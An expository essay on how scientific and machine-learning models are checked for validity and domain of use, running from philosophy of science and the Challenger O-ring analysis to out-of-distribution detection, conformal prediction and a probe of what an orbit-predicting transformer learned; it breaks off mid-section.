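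Cartwright's best-known example, taken from the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath, is a banknote blowing about St Stephen's Square in Vienna. No physicist can predict where it will land. Cartwright argues that it goes beyond the evidence to assume, as many people do, that gravity and the force of the air still determine its path according to Newton's laws, because nobody has a model from which to derive the force of the air.

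A rough calculation shows why the problem is hard. A banknote weighs about a gram. By the drag formula, a wind of five metres per second pushes on the note with a force of more than 15 times its weight when the note faces the wind, but less than a third of its weight when the note is edge-on. The note keeps turning over, and each turn alters the air around it, so a tiny error in its starting angle would soon make a large difference to its path.

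Lawrence Sklar and other critics reply that a law can apply where nobody can do the calculation. Newton thought the true motions of the planets were probably too complicated to calculate exactly, yet later astronomers calculated them to within two or three arcseconds. People can also test the law on the banknote in stages. In a tube without air, the banknote falls as fast as a coin. In a wind tunnel, someone can hold it at a fixed angle, measure the force, and check that it accelerates as expected when released. Cartwright can rightly answer that these arrangements are shielded too, but a wind tunnel can be made gustier by degrees. If the law kept working as the shielding was removed, it would be odd for it to fail outside the laboratory.

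Assuming that a law holds more widely than anyone has shown is also useful in practice. Astronomers found Neptune by assuming that Newton's law applied beyond Saturn. Without that assumption, they would have had no reason to look for the planet. The same assumption later made the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit stand out.

None of this helps predict where the banknote will land. That prediction is outside the domain of validity of every existing model, whether the laws fail in the square or are only too hard to use there.

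## How is a model checked for a particular use?

Most people who use models have to find out whether a model is good enough for a particular decision with only some equations and some measurements. A hydrologist who predicts where polluted groundwater will flow, for example, has no fuller theory from which to estimate the model's error, and no centuries of precise records like the ones astronomers had.

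### Patterns in the residuals

A common first step is to fit the model to the measurements and examine the residuals, which are the differences between the measurements and the fitted model.

Suppose a student times a one-metre pendulum at five amplitudes. She assumes that amplitude doesn't affect the period, so her best estimate of the period is the average of her measurements, 2.05 seconds.

| Amplitude | Measured period | Residual |
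|---|---|---|
| 10° | 2.01 s | −0.04 s |
| 20° | 2.02 s | −0.03 s |
| 30° | 2.04 s | −0.01 s |
| 40° | 2.07 s | +0.02 s |
| 50° | 2.11 s | +0.06 s |

The residuals rise steadily with the amplitude. Random stopwatch errors could be as large as these residuals, which are at most 3% of the period, but five random errors would come out in that order only once in 120 times. The pattern also suggests that her figure will be less accurate for wider swings. At 90 degrees the true period is 2.37 seconds, so her figure would be 13% too short.

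Gelman and Shalizi (2010) point out in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that statistical models usually treat their errors as noise without a pattern. A pattern in the errors therefore counts against the model, even if the errors are small.

### Simulating data from the fitted model

A posterior predictive check tests whether a fitted model can generate imaginary data that look like the real data, as a correct model should. "Posterior" refers to the probabilities someone assigns to the model's unknown numbers after seeing the data.

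Suppose a farmer records 20 days of weather, with D for dry and W for wet:

D D D D D W W W W W W W D D D D D W W W

His model is that each day has the same chance of rain, θ, whatever happened the day before. He starts by treating every value of θ as equally likely. After ten wet days out of 20, the likely values are centred on 50%. He then draws a value of θ from these updated probabilities, simulates 20 days with it, and repeats this many times. In symbols, with y for the real data and y_rep for a simulated set,

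p(y_rep | y) = ∫ p(y_rep | θ) · p(θ | y) dθ

The farmer compares the real and simulated data using a feature called a test statistic. If he picks the number of wet days, the real data look ordinary, because he fitted the model to that number. If he picks the number of times the weather changes, the real data have three changes, while the simulated sets average about nine. Only about eight in 1,000 simulated sets have three or fewer. Real weather evidently persists from day to day more than it does in the model.

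How much this matters depends on what the farmer wants to know. Under the model, the chance that ten more dry days follow a dry day is about 0.1%, but it is about 18% if the weather changes as rarely as it did in his record.

Passing a check is good evidence only if the check would probably have caught the error. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls such a check a severe test, and counting wet days isn't one. Gelman and Shalizi acknowledge that statisticians disagree about whether posterior predictive checks are too weak in general. Checks can also make a correct model look wrong. Someone who tries 20 unrelated statistics on a correct model has about a 64% chance of finding at least one that looks unusual at the 5% level.

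### Why not compare the probabilities of several models?

Many statisticians would instead list the candidate models, calculate how probable each one is given the data, and prefer the most probable. Gelman and Shalizi argue that this method can't reveal that all the models on the list are bad.

Suppose the farmer considers only two models, one with a 50% chance of rain each day and one with a 20% chance. If he thought them equally likely at first, the ten wet days give the 50% model a probability of about 99%. But this calculation uses only the number of wet days, not their order, so he would get the same 99% if the weather had changed every day. The probabilities have to add up to 100%, so some model on the list always looks good.

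The farmer could have included a model with persistent weather. If he had, and had treated every chance of a change as equally likely, the data would have favoured it over the 50% model by about 27 to 1. A defender of the method can therefore say that he should have included it, but Gelman and Shalizi answer that nobody can list every model that might be right. Adding an entry for "none of the above" doesn't help much, because it's unclear how probable the data would be under it, and the value chosen can substantially change all the other probabilities. If every model on the list is false, the calculation generally favours whichever comes closest to the data, which may still fit poorly. A posterior predictive check needs no rival model, so it can show that every model on the list fits poorly.

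Gelman and Shalizi run these checks to learn how a model fails. They take for granted that every model in social science is false, and that with enough data anyone could show it. In one of their examples, researchers modelled how Americans vote and assumed that income had the same effect in every state. Graphs of the data against the model showed a poor fit. When the researchers let the effect vary, they found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut.

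In the same way, the farmer can learn from his failed check that he should add persistence to his model, but he has to check the new model to find out whether it is good enough.

### Verification and validation

Engineers check a computer simulation for two kinds of mistake. Verification tests whether the program solves its equations correctly, and validation tests whether those equations suit the problem.

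Suppose a program calculates how far a ball falls in two seconds without air. It divides the time into short steps and moves the ball through each step at the speed it had when that step began. The exact answer is 19.6 metres. The program gives 17.7 metres with 10 steps, 18.6 with 20 and 19.1 with 40. The error halves whenever the number of steps doubles, as the mathematics of this method predicts, so the programmer has good reason to think the code is right.

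A real table-tennis ball falls only about 12 metres in that time. Using more steps will not bring the program closer to that figure, because the equation leaves out the air. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, argue that engineers can verify programs with high confidence, and that validation is the main bottleneck.

Even verification is limited, because programmers can compare a simulation's results with an exact solution only where one exists, and people mostly write simulations for problems that have none.

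### Can anyone show that a model is true?

Rykiel (1996) found that some authors in ecology considered validation essential and others considered it impossible. The best-known argument that it is impossible comes from *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994). At the time, US agencies were using groundwater models to judge whether radioactive waste would be safe for thousands of years under Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and they called such models "validated".

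Oreskes and colleagues argue that people can prove a statement true only in a closed system, such as a piece of mathematics, where nothing outside can interfere. Natural systems are open. For example, a hydrologist measures how easily water passes through a few small samples of rock, then has to guess a value for blocks that may be kilometres wide. Drilling enough holes to measure every block would change how the water flows.

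Agreement with observations doesn't show that a model is suitable for a particular use, because different models can give the same results. For example, the water level in a set of wells may depend only on the ratio between how much rain soaks in and how easily the rock lets water through. Doubling both numbers leaves the modeled level in every well unchanged but makes the water move twice as fast. Polluted water that would take 1,000 years to reach a river in the original model would take 500 in the new one. Errors can also cancel out, as they did for the child who measured the pendulum's string too long.

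Hydrologists often tune a model to one part of their data and test it on the rest. Oreskes and colleagues report that the model typically fails this test and the modellers adjust it again, which weakens the test by making it part of the tuning. Oreskes and colleagues also cite a review of five studies that checked how groundwater models had performed. None of the models had made accurate predictions, in some cases because the modellers had misunderstood the system and in others because the system had changed in ways they didn't expect.

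They conclude that observations can support a model to some degree but never prove it, and they recommend words like "good" and "poor" in place of "validated". They acknowledge that the logical part of their argument applies to every scientific hypothesis, so it gives no reason to trust groundwater models less than Newton's laws, although the poor record of past predictions does.

### Adequacy for a purpose

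The philosopher Wendy Parker agrees that nobody can show such models to be true, but thinks truth is the wrong thing to test. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, points out that modellers usually know from the start that their model is false, because they built the idealizations in themselves. Saying that observations "confirm" the model can also mislead people into trusting all its results when the observations bear on only some of them.

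On her view, the hypothesis to test is that the model is adequate for a particular purpose. She calls a model adequate in a single case if using it achieves the purpose, and adequate in a type of case if using it is very likely to do so.

In the groundwater example, both versions of the model are adequate for predicting the water levels in the wells, but those levels don't show that either version is adequate for predicting when polluted water will reach the river. Similarly, according to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), climate scientists gave some models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming but not when estimating certain other quantities.

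Adequacy depends on more than how well the model matches the world. A very accurate set of equations may be useless for explaining something if nobody can follow them. Parker also discusses a research group's model for comparing water policies for the Rhine delta in the Netherlands up to the end of the century. The model had to run quickly because the researchers wanted to try out many policies within a five-year programme.

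Sometimes people can test directly whether a model is adequate for a particular use. Suppose forecasters need a model to predict whether the sea will rise to a dangerous level during a hurricane, and it gives the right answer for 30 storms in a row. A model that was right only 90% of the time would do this about 4% of the time, so the forecasters can be fairly confident that theirs is more accurate than that. They can't be confident that it is right 99% of the time, because a model that was right 95% of the time would get all 30 storms right about 20% of the time. The result also applies only to storms like the ones in the test.

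For other purposes, a direct test is impossible or comes too late. A model that predicts how radioactive material will spread after a nuclear accident, for example, should be checked before one happens. Scientists can test it on other materials in other places, but success on flat ground is only weak evidence that it will work for a reactor surrounded by hills. The Rhine researchers checked whether their model would have correctly placed past lake levels above or below the thresholds at which damage begins. They also asked experts whether its responses to changes in the dikes were plausible. Parker notes that the researchers didn't explain why passing these tests was enough.

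Parker's approach doesn't solve the problem Oreskes and colleagues raised. The claim that a model is adequate for predicting conditions in 2100 is still about an open system, and nobody can check it today. But it's a much weaker claim than saying the model is true, and people can use it to work out which evidence to look for. To do that, they also need to know the purpose. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that this can be a problem when one group of scientists produces the data and another uses them, as in research on microbes.

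### When several false models agree

Even if every available model is false, a scientist can still ask whether a result depends on the false parts. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the biologist Richard Levins suggested treating the same problem with several models that make different simplifications but share a biological assumption. If they all lead to a similar result, it probably doesn't come from any one simplification. Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." This method is now called robustness analysis.

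A model of predators and their prey shows how it works. Let x be the number of prey and y the number of predators:

dx/dt = rx − axy

dy/dt = baxy − my

Here r is the growth rate of the prey without predators, a measures how fast each predator kills prey, b is the number of new predators per prey eaten, and m is the predators' death rate. The two populations are in balance when

x = m/(ba) and y = r/a

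Now suppose a farmer sprays a poison that kills both species at a rate p. This lowers the prey's growth rate to r − p and raises the predators' death rate to m + p, so the new balance is

x = (m + p)/(ba) and y = (r − p)/a

With r and m both at 0.5 and p at 0.1, there are 20% fewer predators and 20% more prey, so spraying would not help a farmer get rid of the prey.

The model is unrealistic because prey without predators would multiply forever, and the predators never get full. But if a biologist adds a limit on the prey's food, or on how much a predator can eat, poison still increases the number of prey at the balance point. In all three versions, the predators have to catch more food to make up for their extra deaths, so there must be more prey.

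The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist Steven Orzack objected to this reasoning in 1993. If one of the models is known to be true, a result that they all share must be true. But if all of them are false, or if nobody knows whether any is true, the agreement proves nothing, because the result might come from a shared error. They also objected that robustness analysis is supposed to support a result just by comparing models, without any new observations.

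The predator models do have an assumption in common that could be false. None of them lets predators harm each other. Suppose they fight over territory, which adds a term −ey² to the second equation of the original model. The balance for the prey is then

x = (m + p + e(r − p)/a) / (ba)

The three models gave the same result, but it doesn't always hold in a fourth. In that model, poison reduces the number of prey if e is larger than a, meaning that each predator raises the death rate of other predators by more than it raises the death rate of prey.

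Levins replied that Orzack and Sober had misunderstood the structure of the argument. In *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993), he divides each model into a core, C, that all the models share, and a part, V, that differs between them. If C leads to the result R when combined with each of V₁, V₂ and so on, and these cover every reasonable possibility, then C alone leads to R. If they cover only some possibilities, confidence in the result should grow with the range they cover. Scientists use observations to choose the core and to test what follows from it.

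This answers the charge that robustness analysis tries to do without observations. The models may still share an error, since a biologist who never thinks of predators that fight won't include them among the possibilities. Other defenders make fairly modest claims. *Robustness Analysis* argues that robust results have "a degree of confirmation", and Plutynski (2004), in *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics*, calls the method a tool for something near enough to confirmation. These claims seem right, since agreement between models can show that certain simplifications don't matter, but biologists still need observations, such as counts of prey.

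### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint, but rubber stiffens in the cold and seals less well. The temperature at launch was about 31°F (just below freezing), and the coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F.

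The night before, engineers and managers had discussed the forecast in a three-hour teleconference. They knew that the O-rings had been damaged on seven earlier flights, at temperatures of 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. These seven flights show no obvious link between damage and cold, since three of them were in warm weather. The people who examined the data had left out the flights without damage because they believed those flights contained no information about the effect of temperature.

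The table includes all 23 earlier flights for which there were data.

| Temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–69°F | 6 | 0 |
| 70–75°F | 8 | 3 |
| 76–81°F | 5 | 0 |

Every launch below 65°F damaged an O-ring, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 250. Checking whether cold makes damage more likely requires comparing damage rates at different temperatures. That comparison has to include the flights without damage, because among the damaged flights alone the rate is 100% at every temperature.

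Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley reanalysed the data in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989). They used logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the chance of an event. For the chance that a launch at t degrees Fahrenheit damages at least one O-ring, the curve is roughly

1 / (1 + e^(0.232t − 15.04))

This gives about 9% at 75°F, 94% at 53°F and more than 99.9% at 31°F. All seven damaged flights had landed safely, so Dalal and colleagues also estimated how likely damage was to lead to a complete failure of a joint. They estimated that the probability of a catastrophe was at least 13% at 31°F, and that waiting until it was 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%.

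The 13% is much less certain than the trend. The earlier launches all took place within a range of 28 degrees, and the forecast was 22 degrees below the coldest of them, so the data can't show whether the curve keeps its shape that far out. Dalal and colleagues also knew how the flight had ended, which makes it easier to pick the right variable. But the decision could be made without an accurate probability at 31°F, because the risk seemed to rise as the temperature fell and nobody had evidence of safety near freezing.

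IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes NASA's former head of reliability as saying "Statistics don't count for anything", and argues that the agency's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis contributed to the accident.

With a single variable like temperature, anyone can see from the records that a launch is outside the tested range. This is much harder with thousands of variables, and researchers have developed automatic methods for it. Once people know they are outside the range, they can sometimes test part of the system under the new conditions. During the Challenger investigation, the physicist Richard Feynman squeezed a piece of O-ring rubber in a clamp and put it in a glass of ice water, about one degree warmer than the air at the launch. When he released the rubber, it didn't spring back for several seconds. The experiment couldn't show whether a full-sized joint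 would leak, but it showed how the rubber behaved near the launch temperature, and anyone could have done it before the launch.

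## How can a learned model detect that it is outside its domain?

A learned model is a program that a computer has fitted to examples. For instance, engineers might fit a neural network to 100,000 photographs of retinas, each labelled with a doctor's diagnosis, so that it predicts the diagnosis from the photograph. Unlike a launch temperature, a photograph consists of millions of numbers, and each can be within its usual range even when the whole picture is unlike any the engineers used.

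### What a test score covers

Before fitting a model, engineers usually set aside some examples at random, then count how many of them the fitted model gets right. If the retina model gets 950 out of 1,000 right, its accuracy on future photographs from the same source is very likely between 93.5% and 96.5%. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe this as a contract about the model's average performance on data from the training distribution, so it doesn't cover photographs from a clinic with a different type of camera.

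Distribution shift is any difference between the data that engineers fitted a model to and the data that people use it on. With x for the input and y for the correct answer, the probability of seeing both is

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

and either factor can change. Researchers' names for the kinds of shift vary somewhat, but these are common:

| Kind of shift | What changes | Example for the retina model |
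|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs, P(x), but not how the answer depends on them | A clinic buys a new type of camera |
| Label shift | How common each answer is, but not what each looks like | The model moves to a hospital where more patients are ill |
| Semantic shift | Cases appear for which the model has no correct answer | A patient has a disease that isn't on the model's list |
| Concept shift | How the answer depends on the input, P(y \| x) | Doctors change the criteria for a diagnosis |

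Label shift is easy to overlook because the share of ill eyes changes while ill and healthy eyes each look the same as before. Suppose 90% of ill eyes and 10% of healthy eyes have a certain kind of spot. In a clinic where 10% of patients are ill, an eye with the spot has a 50% chance of being ill. In a hospital where half the patients are ill, the chance is 90%. A model that learned the clinic's figure would badly underestimate the risk at the hospital.

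### Inductive bias and the no-free-lunch theorem

However much we test a model at the clinic, we still need assumptions about other places. For example, a program might learn to recognize poisonous mushrooms from three yes-or-no features, which allow eight kinds of mushroom. If it has the right answers for only six kinds, it must guess the other two. There are four possible combinations of correct answers for those two. Whatever the program guesses, it is right about both kinds in one combination, one kind in two, and neither in the last, so its accuracy on the two kinds averages 50% across the four combinations.

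The no-free-lunch theorem extends this to every learning method. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) states that, averaged over all possible yes-or-no problems, every method has an accuracy of exactly 50% on examples it hasn't been given. To do better, a method needs an inductive bias, a tendency to infer some kinds of pattern rather than others when several fit the data.

The average in the no-free-lunch theorems gives equal weight to every possible pattern, and most of these are as irregular as coin tosses. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* argues that real problems share much structure, and that neural networks have biases that suit it. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) accepts that any method that works from data alone must have a bias, but points out that many standard methods also need the user to supply a model for each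 new problem. The user then has to justify that model for that problem, which is much easier than justifying one method for every problem.

Even trusting held-out examples relies on a bias. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) treats choosing the method that does best on such examples as a learning method itself, so the theorem applies to it too. Scientists who prefer this practice are in effect assuming that some patterns are more likely than others. That assumption has worked well so far, but a test score doesn't show which biases a particular network has, so researchers have had to design separate experiments to probe them.

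### Equal scores, different models

A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the test but differ elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues first illustrate this with a simple epidemic model. Let β be the number of people an infected person infects per day at the start, and D the number of days a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, the number of infections grows at a rate of

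β − 1/D

A disease with β = 0.15 and D = 20 and another with β = 0.6 and D = 2 both grow at a rate of 0.1, or about 10% a day, so early case counts can't distinguish them. The largest share of the population that is infected at any one time is

1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD

which is 30% for the first disease and 1.5% for the second. Forecasters need other information to choose between them, such as how long patients stay infectious.

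The same thing happens with neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the random numbers used during training. On ordinary test pictures, the copies had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated ones. The performance of ten copies of a real model for retinal images also varied more on photographs from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test.

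Underspecification differs from a flaw that all copies share. D'Amour and colleagues cite an earlier case in which a skin-cancer network relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks helped predict the diagnosis in the training data, so training would favor their use in any copy. In an underspecified case, some copies may have learned a pattern that works in the new setting, but the test can't distinguish them from the others.

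The experiments are from 2020 and the networks are small by current standards, though a larger network trained on far more pictures varied in the same way. The experiments also suggest that disagreement between copies of a network could be a warning sign that they are outside their domain. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on about 25% of ordinary test pictures, but on about 51% of photographs showing the same kinds of object in unusual positions and settings.

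### Scoring how unusual an input is

An out-of-distribution detector gives each input a score for how unusual it is and flags any input above a threshold. The system can then pass the case to a person or decline to answer, as some language models do. Most detectors for image classifiers use one of two signals. One is low confidence, meaning that the network doesn't give any answer a high probability. The other is distance. The detector measures how far the network's list of numbers for a picture, z, is from the average list, μ, for the nearest class. A common choice is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

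(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

where Σ records how much the training examples vary in each direction, so that a step in a direction where they hardly vary counts for more.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither signal measures whether an input is outside the network's domain. A network may give low confidence to every label for a picture of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, although such pictures are common in its training data. It may also give high confidence to a label for something entirely new. When they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, its lists for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, because its training had never required it to tell the two apart. The distance-based detector scored a dog as more unusual than a picture of an aeroplane, cat or truck only 54% of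 the time. This percentage, called the AUROC, would be 50% for random guessing.

Li and colleagues tested confidence-based detectors on 14 image classifiers, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary pictures. On average, the detectors missed more than 60% of the unusual ones. If one input in 1,000 is unusual, such a detector raises about 125 false alarms for every unusual input it catches.

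Several obvious remedies have problems of their own:

- Engineers can add a "something else" class. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of something else. It then recognized bottles and cans as something else, but not hamsters and mice.
- They can use disagreement between copies of a network as the signal. But as the training data grow, the copies become more certain and agree more, even about objects that none of them has learned.
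- They can use larger networks. This helps, but even with the largest network in the study, a detector that had practised on the very outliers in question was still more than five points short of a perfect AUROC. That detector was a simple linear one, so a more flexible one might do better.

Another method is to estimate how common each input is in the training data and flag the rare ones. One of Li and colleagues' examples shows why this can fail. Suppose each input is a single number, with ordinary inputs centred on 0 and unusual ones on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Even a perfect description of the ordinary inputs makes 2 and −2 equally rare, although unusual inputs are about 3,000 times as common near 2 as near −2. The best simple rule is to flag everything above 1, which catches 84% of the unusual inputs and wrongly flags 16% of the ordinary ones.

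If the unusual inputs were centred on −2 instead, that rule would catch only about one in 1,000 of them. Flagging inputs at both ends would catch most of either kind, but would double the false alarm rate to 32%. The ordinary data are identical in both cases, so having more of them can't help in choosing the right rule.

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extension of their 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) conclude that nobody should expect a detector of unusual inputs to work everywhere. They call detection learnable if some method, given only ordinary examples, gets as close as one likes to the best possible detector as the number of examples grows, whatever the outliers are. They prove that no method can do this if ordinary and unusual inputs can overlap without restriction, and that under some conditions it is impossible even without any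 overlap. They also find cases where detection is learnable, such as when the outliers clearly differ from ordinary images in both subject and style.

These negative results use a strict definition of learnability, in which a single guarantee has to cover every case at once. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several of them become positive under a weaker definition, non-uniform learnability. But an engineer who doesn't know what the outliers look like still can't tell how many examples are enough.

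Recent measurements also suggest that published scores can be too high. Researchers often tune a detector on one half of a collection of outliers and test it on the other half. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, compared this with testing on a separate collection not used for tuning. The table gives their AUROC figures for classifiers trained on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, two standard image datasets.

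| Detector | ImageNet, same outliers | ImageNet, new outliers | CIFAR-100, same outliers | CIFAR-100, new outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning on outliers | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Tuned combination of 13 summary measures | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| Tuned on the network's full list of numbers | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

The most heavily tuned detector in the table had mostly learned to recognize one collection of outliers. On CIFAR-100, it did worse on new outliers than a detector with no tuning. Lee and Kang did not find this problem when researchers tuned only one number on a separate validation collection, which is common practice. The untuned detector's 89% is well above guessing, so these methods do help detect unusual inputs, but users can't count on a score near 99%.

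### Sets of answers with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction doesn't try to recognize unusual inputs. It replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the usual procedure, which works with any model. With 99 examples, it goes as follows:

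1. Take 99 examples with known answers that played no part in fitting the model.
2. Give each example a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cutoff.
4. For a new case, score every possible answer in the same way and keep those at or below the cutoff.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.80 and the model gives a new patient a 55% chance of mild disease, 30% of severe disease and 15% of no disease. The scores are 0.45, 0.70 and 0.85, so the set contains mild and severe disease.

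The guarantee holds if the new patient and the 99 earlier ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. The score of the new patient's true answer is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest and therefore at or below the cutoff. For n earlier examples and an error rate of α, the cutoff is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

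This argument holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model produces large sets, which may be too vague to use.

The 90% is an average over possible choices of the 99 examples. For one particular choice, the true rate typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. With 1,000 examples, the true rate is usually between 88% and 92%.

The coverage guarantee is also an average over patients. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine that 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. Prediction sets that always contain the right answer for group A and never for group B still have 90% coverage. Engineers can calibrate separately for each group they know about. But according to Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, nobody can guarantee exact coverage for each individual case without making assumptions about the distribution.

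In the same example, a distribution shift that makes group B half the population lowers coverage to 50%, although nothing has changed within either group. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes such failures and the opposite case, in which a shift towards easier examples makes the sets larger than necessary. For covariate shift, engineers can give more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new inputs. They must know how the inputs have changed, and the method assumes that the right answer for each input has stayed the same. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) warns that the guarantee also fails when some diagnoses become more or less common, and recommends recalibrating with new examples from each setting.

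Coverage can fall severely on data from a new source. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models that predict chronic kidney disease, with a target coverage of 90%. Four of them reached it on patients from the original dataset. On a second dataset, coverage for all five was between 20% and 25%, below the 50% expected from guessing at random between the two possible answers. The second dataset was a demonstration set used as a stress test, so the figures don't show what would happen in a typical hospital.

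### Limits declared in advance

Regulators often want to know a learned model's limits before anyone uses it. Chemists use quantitative structure–activity relationship models, or QSARs, to predict properties such as toxicity from a chemical's structure. Since 2004, the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) have called for each QSAR to have a defined applicability domain, the range of chemical structures and predicted values for which the model is reliable to a stated degree.

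The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) tells regulators to check each chemical against this domain, because even a valid model can make unacceptable predictions. The developers might define the domain by ranges for properties such as molecular weight and by the classes of chemical the model is meant for. If a chemical belongs to another class, the regulator should normally disregard the prediction, even if every property is in range. The regulator might make an exception when they need a number for a chemical that nobody can test in a laboratory. Chemicals near the domain's boundary need a closer look.

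Checking the range of each property separately can be misleading. Suppose the training chemicals vary in weight and solubility, but all the heavy ones are insoluble. A heavy, soluble chemical is within both ranges, although the developers had no example like it. The OECD therefore also asks how well the model does on similar substances and whether it has data on all the parts of the molecule. The check on parts matters most for models that look for known toxic fragments, because a chemical in which the model finds none may be harmless or may contain a toxic fragment that the developers never included.

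A declared domain depends on the developers' choice of what to list. Its advantage over an automatic score is that a regulator can inspect the list, disagree with it and check a chemical against it by hand. Narrowing the domain usually makes predictions within it more accurate, but leaves more chemicals without a prediction.

### Familiar inputs and changed relations

Checks that use only the inputs can't detect a pure concept shift. For example, a model could learn to predict a pendulum's period from its length and amplitude, using measurements made on Earth. If someone then takes the pendulum to the Moon, the period becomes about two and a half times as long, but the length and amplitude stay the same, so no calculation based on them can reveal the difference. Conformal prediction would still give a set based on the old cutoff, and a domain stated as a range of lengths and amplitudes would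 still include the pendulum.

An unfamiliar input may be harmless. If a model predicted a pendulum's period from photographs and someone painted the pendulum blue, a detector might flag every new picture, although the paint doesn't affect the period.

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found a similar gap in real data. It followed eight supply-chain classification tasks through the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Standard tests detected a shift in all eight, but the loss of coverage ranged from under 1% to over 70%, and the size of the detected shift was almost unrelated to the size of the loss. The paper suggests that models relying mainly on one input variable are most at risk, but eight tasks are too few to establish this.

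Knowing how a system works helps people decide which changes matter. Someone who knows the formula for a pendulum's period can see that gravity affects it and paint doesn't. For the same reason, the OECD asks model developers to explain, where possible, why a chemical's structure should produce the predicted effect.

When nobody has such an explanation, people can compare some new predictions with the correct answers. Even 20 cases may be enough to notice a large drop in accuracy. A model that is still 95% accurate gets four or more of the 20 wrong less than 2% of the time, while a model whose accuracy has fallen to 70% does so about 89% of the time. But the answers may take years to arrive, for example if the model predicts which patients will lose their sight within a decade.

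## Do AI systems trained to predict learn the underlying laws?

A network that predicts a system well might have learned how the system works, or it might have learned patterns that work for only one task. Researchers have tested this with planets, because orbits are easy to simulate and there are two well-understood ways to predict them, Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces.

### A network that predicts orbits

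Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each. They recorded the positions at regular intervals and trained a transformer, the design behind most language models, to predict the next position from the earlier ones. The network had 109 million adjustable numbers. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins about two million kilometres wide, so the network predicted the next bin by choosing from a fixed list, as a language model does.

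The predictions were excellent, with an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems that were not in the training data. If y is a true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average of the true values, then

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for someone who always guesses the average. One step ahead, the network's mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

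This accuracy doesn't show that the network had learned Newton's law. The simulation left out the planets' pulls on each other, so every planet moved in an exact ellipse, and a method like Kepler's, which doesn't use forces, could have predicted the orbits just as well. The data therefore lacked the small departures from ellipses from which astronomers learned so much about gravity.

### The inductive bias probe

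Vafa and colleagues tested what the network had learned using what they call an inductive bias probe. They gave the network a little further training, or fine-tuning, on a new task, then looked at its predictions for cases the new training had not covered. They reasoned that if two situations are the same according to a law, a network that has learned the law should treat them the same in any new task that depends on that law.

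The board game Othello gives the simplest example. The network receives a game as a list of moves, and different lists can lead to the same board. The probe works as follows:

1. Give each board a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 lists of moves, each with its board's label.
3. Record the copy's answers for other lists of moves.
4. Repeat with new random labels until there are 100 copies.
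5. Compare the copies' answers for pairs of lists.

There is no right answer for a board that wasn't among the examples, but two lists that lead to the same board should still get the same answer. Let m(x) be a copy's answer for the list x, and φ(x) the board that x leads to. The probe has two scores:

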